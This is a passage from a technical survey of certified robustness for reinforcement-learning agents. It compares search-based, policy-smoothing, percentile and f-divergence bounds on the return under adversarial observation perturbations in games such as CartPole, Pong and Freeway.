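where |S| is the number of explored states, |A| the number of actions and T the time to smooth the network in one state. In the worst case |S| is itself exponential in the size of the observation. Their searches took between a few hours and five days. At 2 to 9 seconds per state, five days are enough for roughly 50,000 to 200,000 states, so the method depends on a tree that stays small.

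The size of the search tree depends on the task. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a road and scores a point for each crossing. The cars do not react to the chicken, so many different action sequences probably lead to the same state, and memoization can merge them. In CartPole, the search can prune little because every branch in which the pole is still up has collected the same reward. Wu and colleagues therefore searched only 10 steps in CartPole and in Highway, compared with 200 in the Atari games. The resulting CartPole bound is of little use for judging the reward over a 200-step episode.

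They suggest two ways to speed up the search. In Pong, the search could skip the steps while the ball is flying between the paddles. It could also start with the return under a known attack as an upper bound on the worst-case return, and prune every branch that reaches it.

### Results in Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues compared each bound with the return under an attack by projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a perturbation in small steps and shrinks it whenever it exceeds the budget. They used ten PGD steps at every time step. They ran the attack once for each setting, from the same initial state as the search.

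In Freeway, the bound and the attacked return were equal over a wide range of budgets. Where they are equal, the worst case for that initial state is known exactly, so no better bound exists. The match is less impressive at the ends of the range, because very small budgets change nothing and at very large ones both numbers can be zero. Exact agreement is also easier because the returns are small whole numbers, at most about 3 in 200 steps.

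RadialRL had the highest bounds in Freeway, followed by SA-MDP (CVX), which was trained with computed bounds, and SA-MDP (PGD), which was trained with attacks. In these examples from Wu and colleagues, the best noise scale depends on the budget.

| Agent | Budget ε | Certified return with less noise | Certified return with more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP (CVX) | 0.001 | 3 (σ = 0.005) | 1 (large σ) |
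| RadialRL | 1.2 | 2 (σ = 0.75) | 1 (σ = 1.0) |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1 (σ = 1.5) | 0 (σ = 4.0) |

More noise usually gives a higher bound against strong attacks, but beyond some point it only makes the agent play worse. Each noise scale also defines a different agent, so an operator has to choose one before knowing how strong the attack will be.

In Pong, the search certified a return above zero only for small noise scales and a narrow range of small budgets. SA-MDP (CVX) did best. The search has to follow many changed moves that don't affect who wins the point, because the radii in Pong are smallest when the agent's moves matter least.

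In Highway, the bounds for RadialRL and CARRL were well below the attacked returns at large noise scales. A loose bound or a weak attack could explain the gap, and Wu and colleagues leave open which does. They also found that some agents had the same return under attack but very different certificates.

### The same search with votes

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report higher bounds from a similar search. They designed their method for teams but also compare it with CROP-LoRE on single agents. Their agent uses the voting rule that S-DQN later adopted. For the comparison, they kept CROP-LoRE's tree and queue but replaced the rescaled Q-values with vote shares. They tested both SA-MDP agents in Freeway using the settings of Wu and colleagues (200 steps, 10,000 samples per state and α = 0.05), and the voting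 search gave the better bound for both. In the abstract, they call their bounds "much tighter" than earlier ones, but their single-agent evidence comes from one game and two networks.

Voting and averaging can choose different actions, so the comparison is between two different policies. A higher certified return is useful whether it comes from a tighter bound or from a policy that is harder to attack. It shows that the bound is tighter only if both policies have the same worst-case return, since the voting agent may be harder to attack.

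One of the two explanations Mu and colleagues give for their result is that CROP-LoRE relies on Lipschitz continuity, which they consider looser than bounds on probabilities. But the Lipschitz constant L does not appear in CROP-LoRE's radii, which come from the same Φ⁻¹ formula that Mu and colleagues apply to vote shares.

Voting itself is a more likely cause. Where one action wins narrowly but consistently, voting gives much larger radii than averaging, so the search has fewer branches to follow. Intervals designed for counts also help. With 10,000 samples and two actions, an exact bound raises the largest possible radius from CROP's 2.25σ to 3.43σ.

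Their other explanation is that the search leaves out actions that never received a vote. Mu (2023) gives the full single-agent algorithm in *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)*. The algorithm builds its list of possible actions only from the sampled votes, so an action without votes never enters the tree or the queue at any budget.

An action that received no votes in 10,000 draws may still have a small probability of winning one. At 95% confidence, this probability can be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003. The classifier bound shows how far an attack can raise it:

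Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.0003) + ‖δ‖/σ) = Φ(−3.43 + ‖δ‖/σ).

A perturbation of 2σ can raise the probability to about 0.08, and one of 3.5σ to about 0.53. The agent takes the action with the most votes, and with |A| actions the winner needs a share of at least 1/|A|. Leaving out an unseen action is therefore sound for all budgets below

σ(3.43 + Φ⁻¹(1/|A|)).

The next table gives this limit for one state, and for 1,000 states with a total error of 5% and one unseen action per state.

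| Number of actions | One state | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.43σ | 3.09σ |
| 3 (Freeway) | 3.00σ | 2.66σ |
| 6 (Pong) | 2.46σ | 2.13σ |

The largest budget in Wu and colleagues' Freeway examples is 1.6σ (ε = 1.2 with σ = 0.75). At such budgets, omitting unseen actions is sound but does not tighten the bound, because a search that used their correct radius would omit them too.

Above the limit, the bound can be wrong. If all 10,000 votes go to the same action in every state of the undisturbed episode, the tree consists of a single path, and the algorithm certifies the undisturbed return for any ε, even one large enough to replace the whole observation. A simple fix is to put each unseen action in the queue with the limit as its radius. The certified return then stays the same for ε below the limit and can fall for ε above it.

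The printed algorithm also sums Q-values along each path, whereas CROP-LoRE sums rewards. A Q-value already includes expected future rewards, so the sum would count them repeatedly and would not bound the return. This is probably a notation error.

Mu also argues that the voting search is faster because the running-time formula counts only the actions that received votes. But most of the time goes into running the network on noisy copies, and a single run of a DQN gives the Q-values of all actions, so any real speedup has to come from having fewer branches. Mu reports running times between 30 minutes and two days. These vary with the number of agents, so they are not directly comparable with the few hours to five days for CROP-LoRE.

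## Certifying the return against an adaptive attacker

Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) doesn't need the deterministic simulator, finite set of actions or small search tree that CROP-LoRE requires. The agent follows a single-draw policy, and the tester records the returns of many complete episodes without an attacker. The distribution of these returns gives a lower bound on the mean return under every attack within an episode budget B. Proving that this bound holds against adaptive attackers is the hard part.

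### The setting and the theorem

Kumar and colleagues model an episode as an exchange between two systems. One contains the agent and the environment, and the other contains the attacker and the source of noise. Each step t has four parts:

1. The first system sends a token, which holds the current state, its observation o_t and the agent's previous action.
2. The attacker reads the token and chooses the perturbation δ_t.
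3. The second system draws the noise z_t and sends back the offset η_t = δ_t + z_t.
4. The agent acts on o_t + η_t, and the environment moves to its next state.

The attacker may use all earlier tokens and offsets, so it knows all earlier noise exactly. As with action certificates, only the noise not yet drawn has to stay hidden.

Each token may depend randomly on everything before it, so the theorem covers random environments, agents with memory and agents that observe only part of the state. It makes no assumptions about the neural network or the rewards.

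Let h be any yes-or-no fact about the finished episode, such as "the return is at least 150". If h is true with probability at least p without an attack, then under every attack with episode budget B it is true with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the same formula as for an attacker who fixes all perturbations before the episode, so the guarantee is no weaker against adaptive attackers. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, it gives Φ(1.645 − 1) ≈ 0.74, so an event that happens in 95% of episodes without an attack still happens in at least 74% of attacked ones. The same argument gives an upper bound on the probability of an accident, with a plus sign in place of the minus. At B = σ, an attack can raise the probability of a crash from 0.001 to at most 0.018.

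The theorem requires the attacker to stay within the budget in every episode. An attacker whose squared norm only averages B² over many episodes can do more damage. For p = 0.9999 and B = σ, the theorem guarantees a probability of 0.997. An attacker who uses a perturbation of norm 4σ in one episode out of 16, and none in the others, can lower the overall probability to as little as 0.96.

### Reducing every attacker to a single shift

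The proof replaces the attacker with simpler ones, without ever making the worst case milder.

The proof begins with attackers who choose their perturbations at random. Given everything that has happened up to some step, the probability of h is an average over the perturbations the attacker might draw, so at least one of them gives a probability no higher than the average. An attacker who always picks that perturbation is at least as strong and stays within the same budget. Repeating this at every step produces a deterministic attacker, whose perturbations anyone can recompute from the tokens and offsets.

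A deterministic attacker may still leave part of the budget unused. Kumar and colleagues lengthen the last perturbation until the total norm is exactly B, and show that this cannot raise the worst-case probability of h. A simpler way to see this is to add a dummy observation after the episode ends. The attacker uses the remaining budget there, along the first coordinate, and the return does not change because the agent has already finished.

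The last part of the proof works backwards from the dummy observation and merges the final two perturbations, at steps t and t + 1, into one. Fixing the history up to the choice of δ_t fixes both the vector δ_t and the norm left for step t + 1, which is whatever remains of B. The attack therefore shifts the Gaussian noise of these two steps by a fixed vector, as in the classifier proof. The worst set has a flat boundary, and its probability depends only on the length of the shift. A single perturbation at step t along the first coordinate, with norm √(‖δ_t‖² + ‖δ_{t+1}‖²), therefore gives the same probabilities as the original two perturbations, both with and without the attack.

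Repeating this merger reduces the attack to adding B to the first number in the first observation and doing nothing afterward. Kumar and colleagues call this result an adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma. The worst-case event under this attack is that the first coordinate of the first offset stays below σΦ⁻¹(p). This event has probability p without an attack, and a shift of B lowers that to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), which is the bound in the theorem.

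The single shift is usually a poor attack on a real agent. In CartPole, it would falsify the cart's position at the first step and leave the remaining 199 observations unchanged. The proof shows, however, that its worst case is at least as bad as that of any other attack.

### Why the strategy makes no difference

There is also a shorter explanation, based on the ratio of densities in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Take a deterministic attacker who always spends exactly B, and compare how likely a given episode is with and without the attack. The agent and the environment respond to an offset in the same way whether or not it contains an attack, so their probabilities cancel. The logarithm of the ratio is

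(δ_1·η_1 + δ_2·η_2 + … + δ_H·η_H)/σ² − B²/(2σ²),

where the sum includes the dummy step if there is one.

Without an attack, the offsets are pure noise, so given the history, each term δ_t·η_t is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²‖δ_t‖². The attacker can choose each variance along the way, but the variances always add up to σ²B². The sum of the terms therefore behaves like the position of a randomly moving particle after a fixed total time. The attacker only chooses how to divide that time into steps, which doesn't affect the distribution of the final position. The log-ratio is therefore Gaussian with mean −B²/(2σ²) and variance B²/σ², whatever the strategy.

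Under attack, each offset also contains δ_t, which adds B² to the sum and raises the mean to +B²/(2σ²). The variance stays the same, so the two bell curves are B/σ standard deviations apart for every strategy. The worst-case probability in the Neyman–Pearson lemma depends only on these two curves, so it is also the same for every strategy.

This argument works only if the attacker spends the full budget. If the amount spent depended on the noise, the variances would add up to a total that varied between episodes, and the sum would in general not be Gaussian.

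In the earlier two-step example, the boundary of the worst set jumps from c to −c where the two halves of the plane meet. Within each half, the set's probability is Φ(c/σ) without the attack and Φ((c − b)/σ) with it. A flat boundary at height c and a constant shift of b give the same two probabilities, so the jump does not affect the bound.

### The same result in differential privacy

The same theorem appears in research on differential privacy, where an analyst asks questions about a confidential data set and receives noisy answers that should hardly reveal whether the data include a particular person. An analyst who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers corresponds to an adaptive attacker. The data set with and without that person corresponds to the episode with and without an attack.

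Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, use this connection to certify image classifiers that work in several steps. For example, a first noisy look at the image determines which pixels the second step uses. If step i has noise scale σ_i, the whole procedure has the same certified radius as a single step with noise scale

σ = 1/√(1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2² + … + 1/σ_k²).

Optimally averaging k independent noisy copies gives the same noise scale, so adapting carries no penalty. Here the classifier adapts, and its designer fixes each step's share of the total budget in advance, so this result alone does not cover an attacker who decides during the episode how much of the budget to use at each step.

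Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove the more general case. In the terms used here, their proof starts from a single Gaussian number W with variance 1, whose mean is 0 without an attack and B/σ with one. They then generate the entire exchange from W without knowing which mean applies. At step t, a simulator returns

(‖δ_t‖/B)·W + U_t,

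where U_t is extra noise that does not depend on W. The simulator chooses it so that the answers have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and to do this it needs to know only the perturbation sizes up to step t. The result has exactly the distribution of the real exchange. An observer of the whole episode therefore learns no more about the attack than an observer of W, and no event can change more in probability than it could for one Gaussian shifted by B/σ. Smith and Thakurta do not cite Kumar and colleagues, who had published their lemma more than a year earlier.

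In differential privacy, a privacy filter enforces the budget. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes the filter as an intermediary that monitors the questions and stops the exchange to keep it within the total. Nothing comparable restrains an agent's attacker, so B is an assumption about what the attacker can do.

### From probabilities to the mean return

The theorem bounds the probability of one event, while a reward certificate usually concerns the mean return. The two are linked by a standard identity. If the return R is never negative, its mean is the integral of P(R ≥ x) over all thresholds x from 0 upwards. Applying the theorem at every threshold gives the CDF bound:

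mean return under attack ≥ ∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(R ≥ x)) − B/σ) dx.

The name refers to the cumulative distribution function of the returns. If returns can be negative, adding a constant to all of them makes the formula apply.

Suppose a CartPole agent has a return of 200 in 80% of its noisy episodes, 100 in 15% and 20 in 5%, so its mean return is 176. With B = σ, the bound on the mean return is a sum over the thresholds 20, 100 and 200. Each threshold contributes the guaranteed probability of reaching it multiplied by its distance from the previous threshold, starting from 0.

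| Threshold | Probability without attack | Guaranteed probability | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 × 1.00 = 20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 80 × 0.74 ≈ 59 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 100 × 0.44 ≈ 44 |

The certified mean return is 123. Wang and colleagues write the bound as the same kind of sum, using each return observed in the test episodes as a threshold.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) developed the bound in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* for the confidence scores of image classifiers. They point out that the average alone leaves out a lot of information. For an agent whose return is 100 in every noisy episode, the CDF bound stays at 100 for any budget, because an event with probability 1 keeps probability 1. An agent whose return is 200 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest also has a mean of 100, but at B = σ its bound falls to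 200 × Φ(−1) ≈ 32.

When the returns follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the integral simplifies to

m − s·B/σ.

Each unit of B/σ costs one standard deviation of the return. Consistent agents therefore have better certificates than erratic ones with the same mean.

The shifted distribution also bounds other measures that rise with the return, such as the exponential utility, which penalises variable returns. Li and colleagues derive certificates for this utility by another method.

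The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of episodes, so the certificate first lowers them by a margin for sampling error. The tester can reuse the same episodes for every budget B, but needs new ones for a new noise scale σ because it changes the agent's behaviour. Repeating the calculation for another budget takes little time. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which proposes a rival bound, measured 0.04 seconds per budget in CartPole.

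### What "tight" means here

Kumar and colleagues show that their bound is tight by constructing a one-step game in which an attack reaches it. The agent picks action 1, which earns a fixed reward, if the first number of its noisy observation is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value. Otherwise it picks action 2, which earns nothing. Without an attack, the agent earns the reward with probability p. An attacker who adds B to the first number lowers this probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

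Therefore, no sound certificate that uses only p, B and σ can guarantee a higher return. The CDF bound, which uses the whole distribution of returns, is also the best possible for the information it uses. In the CartPole example above, the matching one-step game gives a reward of 200, 100 or 20, which falls in steps as the first number rises. A single shift of size σ lowers the probabilities at all thresholds at once, reducing the mean to exactly 123.

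The theorem is also tight in the worst case when applied to a per-step budget with B = ε√H. Suppose the agent's action at each step is the first number of its noisy observation, and the environment gives a reward at the end only if the sum of the actions stays below a limit. An attacker who adds ε at each of the H steps shifts the sum by Hε. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√H, so the shift is ε√H/σ standard deviations, which equals B/σ.

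As with classifiers, the bound is tight only in the worst case, and an attacker may do far less damage in CartPole or Pong. A certificate can give a stronger guarantee for such games only if it uses more information about the game than the returns provide.

### Experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole, one-round Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car, where the action is a continuous number. The two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, repeat the agent's previous action at random, because otherwise an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore its observations.

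They trained every agent with noise, then computed each certificate from 10,000 noisy episodes, at 95% confidence. The times below are their measured times per episode on one NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card, multiplied by 10,000.

| Task | Frames the agent sees | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 or 5 | 20 to 33 minutes |
| One-round Pong | 4 | 1.1 to 1.3 hours |
| Mountain Car | not stated | 1.9 to 2.5 hours |
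| Freeway | 4 | 3.8 hours |
| Full-length Pong | 4 | 11 to 13 hours |

Policy smoothing thus certifies all 200 steps of CartPole in about half an hour, whereas CROP-LoRE's search covered only 10.

In one-round Pong, the mean return is the share of episodes the agent wins, so certifying it takes a single application of the theorem. This gives the following guaranteed win rates, before accounting for sampling error.

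| Win rate without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

In CartPole, the return is at least t exactly when the pole is still up at step t. Kumar and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of surviving to each of the 200 steps, apply the theorem to each one and add up the results. This is the CDF bound with the probabilities estimated differently.

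For comparison, Kumar and colleagues attacked agents trained and run without noise. At each step, the attacker looks for a small perturbation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value for the true observation. To save its budget for important moments, it attacks only if the loss in Q-value exceeds a threshold, and stops enlarging the perturbation as soon as the action changes. They tried several thresholds and report results for the most damaging one at each budget, averaged over 1,000 episodes (250 in Mountain Car).

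In one-round Pong and CartPole, the certified return of the smoothed agent was higher than the measured return of the undefended agent under this attack. For single-frame CartPole, the paper reports this advantage at large perturbations. The comparison favours the undefended agent, since a stronger attack could lower its return further, while no attack within the budget can lower the smoothed agent's return below the certified value. The paper highlights this advantage only for these two tasks, so the evidence for Freeway and Mountain Car is weaker.

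Part of the smoothed agent's advantage in CartPole comes from a weak undefended baseline. The undefended agent that sees five frames was much easier to attack than the one that sees a single frame. Kumar and colleagues suspect that having 20 inputs instead of four makes its Q-network more complex and therefore more vulnerable. A single CartPole frame contains the complete state, so without noise the agent doesn't need the extra frames to solve the task.

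The certified budgets are small for images. Wang and colleagues repeated the certification on one-round Pong with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel of a single frame by one grey level out of 255 is a perturbation of norm 84/255 ≈ 0.33. At σ = 0.1, this is 3.3σ, and an agent that wins 99% of its episodes is guaranteed to win only 17% under a perturbation of that size. An attacker can also concentrate the budget on one pixel, where a perturbation of norm 0.1 is a change of about 25 grey levels.

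In CartPole with σ = 0.2, a budget of B = σ covers one angle reading that is off by 0.2 radians, almost the tilt at which the episode ends, or an error of 0.014 radians (0.8 degrees) at each of the 200 steps. But even without an attack, the agent has to balance the pole while the smoothing noise regularly changes the angle reading by 0.2 radians.

The bound also depends strongly on the agent. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a training method designed for certification doubled the certified return in five-frame CartPole at σ = 0.4, for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The theorem and the number of episodes were the same, so the gain came entirely from agents that play better under noise.

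### Why the certificate fails for full-length Pong

In a full game of Pong, which continues until one side scores 21 points, the smoothed agent's certified score was no longer above the undefended agent's score under attack. Kumar and colleagues call the certificate vacuous and attribute this to the game's structure. The bound assumes a worst-case game in which one perturbation can ruin all future rewards. In Pong, an attack on one point has little effect on the others because the ball's position does not carry over between points, although the paddles and the ball's momentum do.

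They also note that an attacker needs a total budget √n times as large to attack n points as hard as one, but the agent cannot tolerate √n times as much noise.

A simplified game shows how loose the CDF bound can be. Suppose the agent plays 25 separate points, each decided by a single observation, and wins each with probability 0.95 under noise. Its expected score is 23.75. An attacker with B = 2.5σ does the most damage by perturbing each observation by 0.5σ, which lowers the win probability to 0.87 at worst and the expected score to about 21.8. The CDF bound does not use the fact that the points are separate, and certifies an expected score of only 20.3.

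This gap is modest because luck averages out over 25 points, so the total score varies little, and the CDF bound is tighter when the score varies less. By the bell-curve formula, the certified loss is about s·B/σ. The standard deviation s and the required budget B each grow with √n, so the loss grows in proportion to n, as the score does. If the points are nearly independent and the distribution of scores is known exactly, the √n argument therefore cannot by itself explain a vacuous certificate.

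Sampling error makes a much larger difference in this example. With 10,000 episodes and the confidence band Kumar and colleagues used for full-length Pong, the certified score drops from 20.3 to about 8. The band lowers every probability by 0.014, so even a score the agent reaches in every test episode gets a probability of only 0.986. At B = 2.5σ, the theorem reduces this to 0.39. Sampling error may therefore account for much of the failure in the full game.

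## Lipschitz, percentile and divergence bounds on the return

The CDF bound uses the whole distribution of returns. For single-draw policies, Wu and colleagues derived two bounds that need less information. The expectation bound uses the mean return, and the percentile bound uses a single percentile. Their CROP-GRE procedure computes both from the same 10,000 noisy episodes. A later method, ReCePS, solves a small optimisation problem over the recorded returns, and also covers attackers who change the agent's actions instead of its observations.

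### The expectation bound

The expectation bound applies the Lipschitz argument for averaged Q-values to a whole episode. The input is now the long vector of perturbations from all H steps, and the output is the return, which lies between J_min and J_max. Averaged over the noise, the return changes by at most L per unit of perturbation, where

L = ((J_max − J_min)/σ) · √(2/π).

A per-step budget of ε allows a total perturbation of norm ε√H, so

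mean return under attack ≥ mean return without attack − L·ε√H.

The CartPole agent in the earlier example has a mean return of 176 on a scale from 0 to 200. For ε√H = σ, the Lipschitz bound is 176 − 160 = 16, whereas the CDF bound is 123. The constant L is again twice as large as necessary, and halving it would raise the Lipschitz bound to 96. The Lipschitz bound also subtracts the maximum possible loss for every unit of budget, but a mean return can fall that fast only near the middle of its range, and this agent starts near the top.

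Even for an agent with a perfect score, the bound drops to J_min once the episode budget reaches 1.25σ. Over 500 steps, this corresponds to a per-step budget of only 0.056σ.

Wu and colleagues take J_min and J_max from the game's specification, which can make the range much wider than the returns the agent gets. In the Pong episode they illustrate, the agent wins a point about every 80 steps, or roughly six points in 500 steps. With the full-game range of −21 to 21, a budget of 0.1σ lowers the bound by 3.4 points, and sampling error lowers it by another 1.2% of the range. Wu and colleagues conclude that the expectation bound is too loose for practical use.

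### The percentile bound

The percentile bound does not depend on J_min or J_max. It guarantees that the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

The proof is the one for the median action of S-PPO, with returns in place of torques.

For the median (p = 0.5) and ε√H = σ, p′ is 0.159. The CartPole agent gets a return of 20 in 5% of its episodes, 100 in 15% and 200 in the rest, so its 15.9th percentile is 100, and no attack within this budget can push the median below 100. The guaranteed median is 200 for budgets up to 0.84σ, 100 up to 1.64σ and 20 beyond that. The guaranteed median is always a return that the agent has had.

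With a finite sample, the tester sorts the m recorded returns and reads a slightly lower rank than p′·m. The rank k is the largest one for which

P(fewer than k of the m returns fall below the true p′-th percentile) ≤ α,

and a binomial formula gives this probability. For m = 10,000, p′ = 0.159 and α = 0.05, the tester reads about the 1,527th lowest return instead of the 1,587th.

The sample size also limits the budget that can be certified. If p′ is below 0.0003, even the lowest of 10,000 returns may lie above the true percentile, and there is no certificate. For the median, this happens once the episode budget exceeds 3.43σ, or 0.153σ per step over 500 steps. Wu and colleagues describe this limit as usually large enough, but at the noise scales that most of their Pong agents tolerate, it is only between 0.0015 and 0.0046 per step. For comparison, changing one pixel by one grey level out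 of 255 is a perturbation of 0.0039.

A guaranteed median also doesn't bound the return in the worse half of the episodes. A tester concerned about rare failures can certify the 5th percentile instead, but only up to an episode budget of about 1.8σ.

Both CROP-GRE bounds hold against adaptive attackers, as the theorem of Kumar and colleagues shows. Wu and colleagues state that CROP-GRE does not apply to such attackers, because their own proof fixes the noise for all steps in advance. Applying Kumar and colleagues' theorem to the event that the return is at least the p′-th percentile of the unattacked returns gives the percentile bound directly. The theorem also implies that an attack lowers the probability of reaching any threshold by at most B/(σ√(2π)). Integrating this over all thresholds from J_min to J_max shows that the expected return falls by at most L·B/2, which is half of what the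 expectation bound subtracts.

### Both bounds in Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues computed the expectation bound and the percentile bound on the median for episodes of 500 steps at 95% confidence. Most of these experiments finished within three hours. In both games, the percentile bound was much tighter than the expectation bound, and the return under a PGD attack never fell below either. Part of the difference in tightness may arise because one bound applies to the median and the other to the mean. In the CartPole example, the median without an attack is 200 and the mean is 176.

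In Freeway, RadialRL had the best percentile bounds. The bounds for RadialRL and both versions of SA-MDP hardly fell when the noise scale and the attack budget grew together. The formula gives this result for an agent that plays equally well under more noise, since p′ depends only on the ratio of ε to σ. The bounds for the agents that play badly under noise fell as the noise grew.

In Pong, the two SA-MDP agents did best, each at a different noise scale. The percentile bound was also tighter than the expectation bound in CartPole and in Highway, where an episode lasts at most 30 steps.

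### Replacing attacks by a set of distributions

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* introduced ReCePS, which works with the probability distribution of whole episodes. Let P₀ be this distribution without an attack and P₁ the distribution under some attack. The likelihood ratio z = P₁/P₀ measures how much more likely the attack makes a given episode. An f-divergence averages a function of this ratio over unattacked episodes:

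D_f(P₁‖P₀) = E₀[f(z)],

where E₀ is the average under P₀, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal, and it is never negative.

ReCePS uses three kinds of f-divergence:

- Total variation has f(z) = ½|z − 1|. It equals the largest change in the probability of any event.
- The hockey-stick divergence has f(z) = max(z − λ, 0) − max(1 − λ, 0), with a parameter λ. For λ = 2, an attack can double the probability of an episode at no cost, and only the excess counts. For λ = 1, it is the same as total variation.
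- The Rényi divergence of order β is the logarithm of E₀[z^β], divided by β − 1. For β > 1, ReCePS works with f(z) = z^β − 1, which carries the same information.

For a given budget, no attack can push the divergence from P₀ above some limit D. ReCePS minimizes the mean return over all distributions within D of P₀. Every distribution that an allowed attack can produce is in this set, so the minimum is a sound lower bound, but it may be loose because the set also contains distributions that no attack can produce. The paper calls the solution the optimal value, though it is optimal only over this larger set.

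The method comes from *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) points out its main difficulty, which is that someone has to work out the limit D by hand for each type of noise and each divergence. For Gaussian noise, this is easy even with an adaptive attacker. An f-divergence depends only on the distribution of the likelihood ratio, and this distribution is the same for every strategy that spends the full budget. With b = B/σ, the limit is 2Φ(b/2) − 1 for total variation and exp(β(β − 1)b²/2) − 1 for the Rényi version. For the hockey-stick divergence with λ ≥ 1 it is

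Φ(b/2 − ln(λ)/b) − λΦ(−b/2 − ln(λ)/b).

### The problem in two variables

Searching over all distributions of episodes directly is impossible, but the problem has a dual form with only two unknown numbers. It uses the convex conjugate of f,

f*(x) = the maximum of xy − f(y) over all y ≥ 0.

By this definition, xz ≤ f(z) + f*(x) for every x and every z ≥ 0. Let R be the return, set x = (κ − R)/ν for any numbers κ and ν > 0, multiply by ν and average over unattacked episodes. Since E₀[zR] is the mean return under attack and E₀[z] = 1, this gives

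mean return under attack ≥ κ − νD − ν·E₀[f*((κ − R)/ν)].

The right-hand side contains only unattacked returns, which the tester can sample. It is a valid bound for every choice of κ and ν, and the best choice gives exactly the lowest mean return in the set.

For total variation, the worst distribution moves a share D of the probability from the highest returns to the lowest. In the CartPole example with B = σ, D is 0.383, so 38.3% of the episodes drop from 200 to 20. The mean falls by 0.383 × 180 ≈ 69, from 176 to 107. The other divergences give somewhat higher bounds for the same agent.

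| Divergence | Limit D for B = σ | Certified mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.383 | 107 |
| Rényi, β = 2 | 1.718 | 110 |
| Hockey-stick, λ = 2 | 0.191 | 118 |

A bound based on a single divergence uses only part of what is known about Gaussian noise. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, constraining all hockey-stick divergences at once gives optimal certificates. ReCePS uses one value of λ at a time and tunes it to get the highest bound.

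The total-variation and hockey-stick versions also require the lowest possible return. If the tester uses the lowest return in the sample, which is 20 in the example, the certified return can never fall below 20, even though a strong attack may cause episodes with lower returns. Using a known minimum avoids this problem. With a minimum of 0, the total-variation bound in the example drops from 107 to 99.

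### The algorithm

ReCePS computes a certificate in four steps:

1. Choose a divergence and calculate its limit D for the attack budget.
2. Run 1,000 noisy episodes without an attacker, and use a standard convex solver to find the κ and ν that give the highest bound for these returns.
3. Run 10,000 new episodes with κ and ν fixed. Compute f*((κ − R)/ν) for each one and take the average.
4. Add a margin for sampling error to this average and insert it into the formula for the bound.

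The samples are separate for the same reason as in the classifier procedure of Cohen and colleagues. The solver picks the κ and ν that look best on the first 1,000 returns, so the bound for those returns tends to be too high. The new episodes give an unbiased estimate, and a poor choice in the second step can only make the bound looser. For the same reason, the tester should choose λ before drawing the second sample.

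The second step of the printed algorithm sums the f* terms, whereas the theorem requires their average. Even if the code also summed them, the certificate would still be sound, because every pair of κ and ν gives a valid bound.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, it is 1.6% of the range of the f* values. In the CartPole example, this lowers the total-variation bound from 107 to 104 and the hockey-stick bound from 118 to 112. The hockey-stick bound drops more because its f* values have twice the range.

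### Budgets in the ℓ1 norm

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* presents a certificate, based on total variation and Gaussian noise, against attackers whose perturbations have a limited ℓ1 norm over the whole episode. The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

Any certificate for a Euclidean budget also holds for an ℓ1 budget of the same size, because a vector's Euclidean norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm. The CDF bound and the hockey-stick version of ReCePS therefore cover ℓ1 attacks without any change. The hockey-stick version includes total variation as the case λ = 1, so with the best λ its bound is at least as tight as the total variation bound, apart from sampling error.

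Both published versions of the paper give the total variation distance for an ℓ1 budget ε as 2Φ(ε/(2σ²) − 1). This cannot be correct, because it equals 0.32 at ε = 0, where the two distributions are identical and the distance must be zero. For σ = 0.2, it also exceeds the maximum possible distance of 1 at any budget above 0.08. The standard result for two Gaussians is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where ε is the Euclidean distance between their centres, and it is also a valid upper bound for an ℓ1 budget of ε. The printed formula is probably a misprint of this one.

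The experiments cover ℓ1 budgets up to 0.5 in CartPole, with σ = 0.1 and 0.2, and up to 0.4 in Freeway, with σ = 0.03 and 0.05. More noise made the agents more robust, but too much lowered their returns. The README of the *ReCePS* code repository equates a CartPole setting of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the CartPole noise scales may be twice as large as labelled.

These budgets are small for an attack spread over many readings. A 200-step CartPole episode has 800 readings, and changing each by 0.001 takes an ℓ1 budget of 0.8 but a Euclidean budget of 0.028.

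### A limited number of altered actions

ReCePS also certifies the return against an attacker who changes the agent's action in up to K steps. Noise on the observations does not help against this attack, so the agent randomises its actions instead. At each step, it plays its chosen action with probability 1 − e and another action with probability e. The certificate uses the Rényi divergence, with β tuned to give the highest bound.

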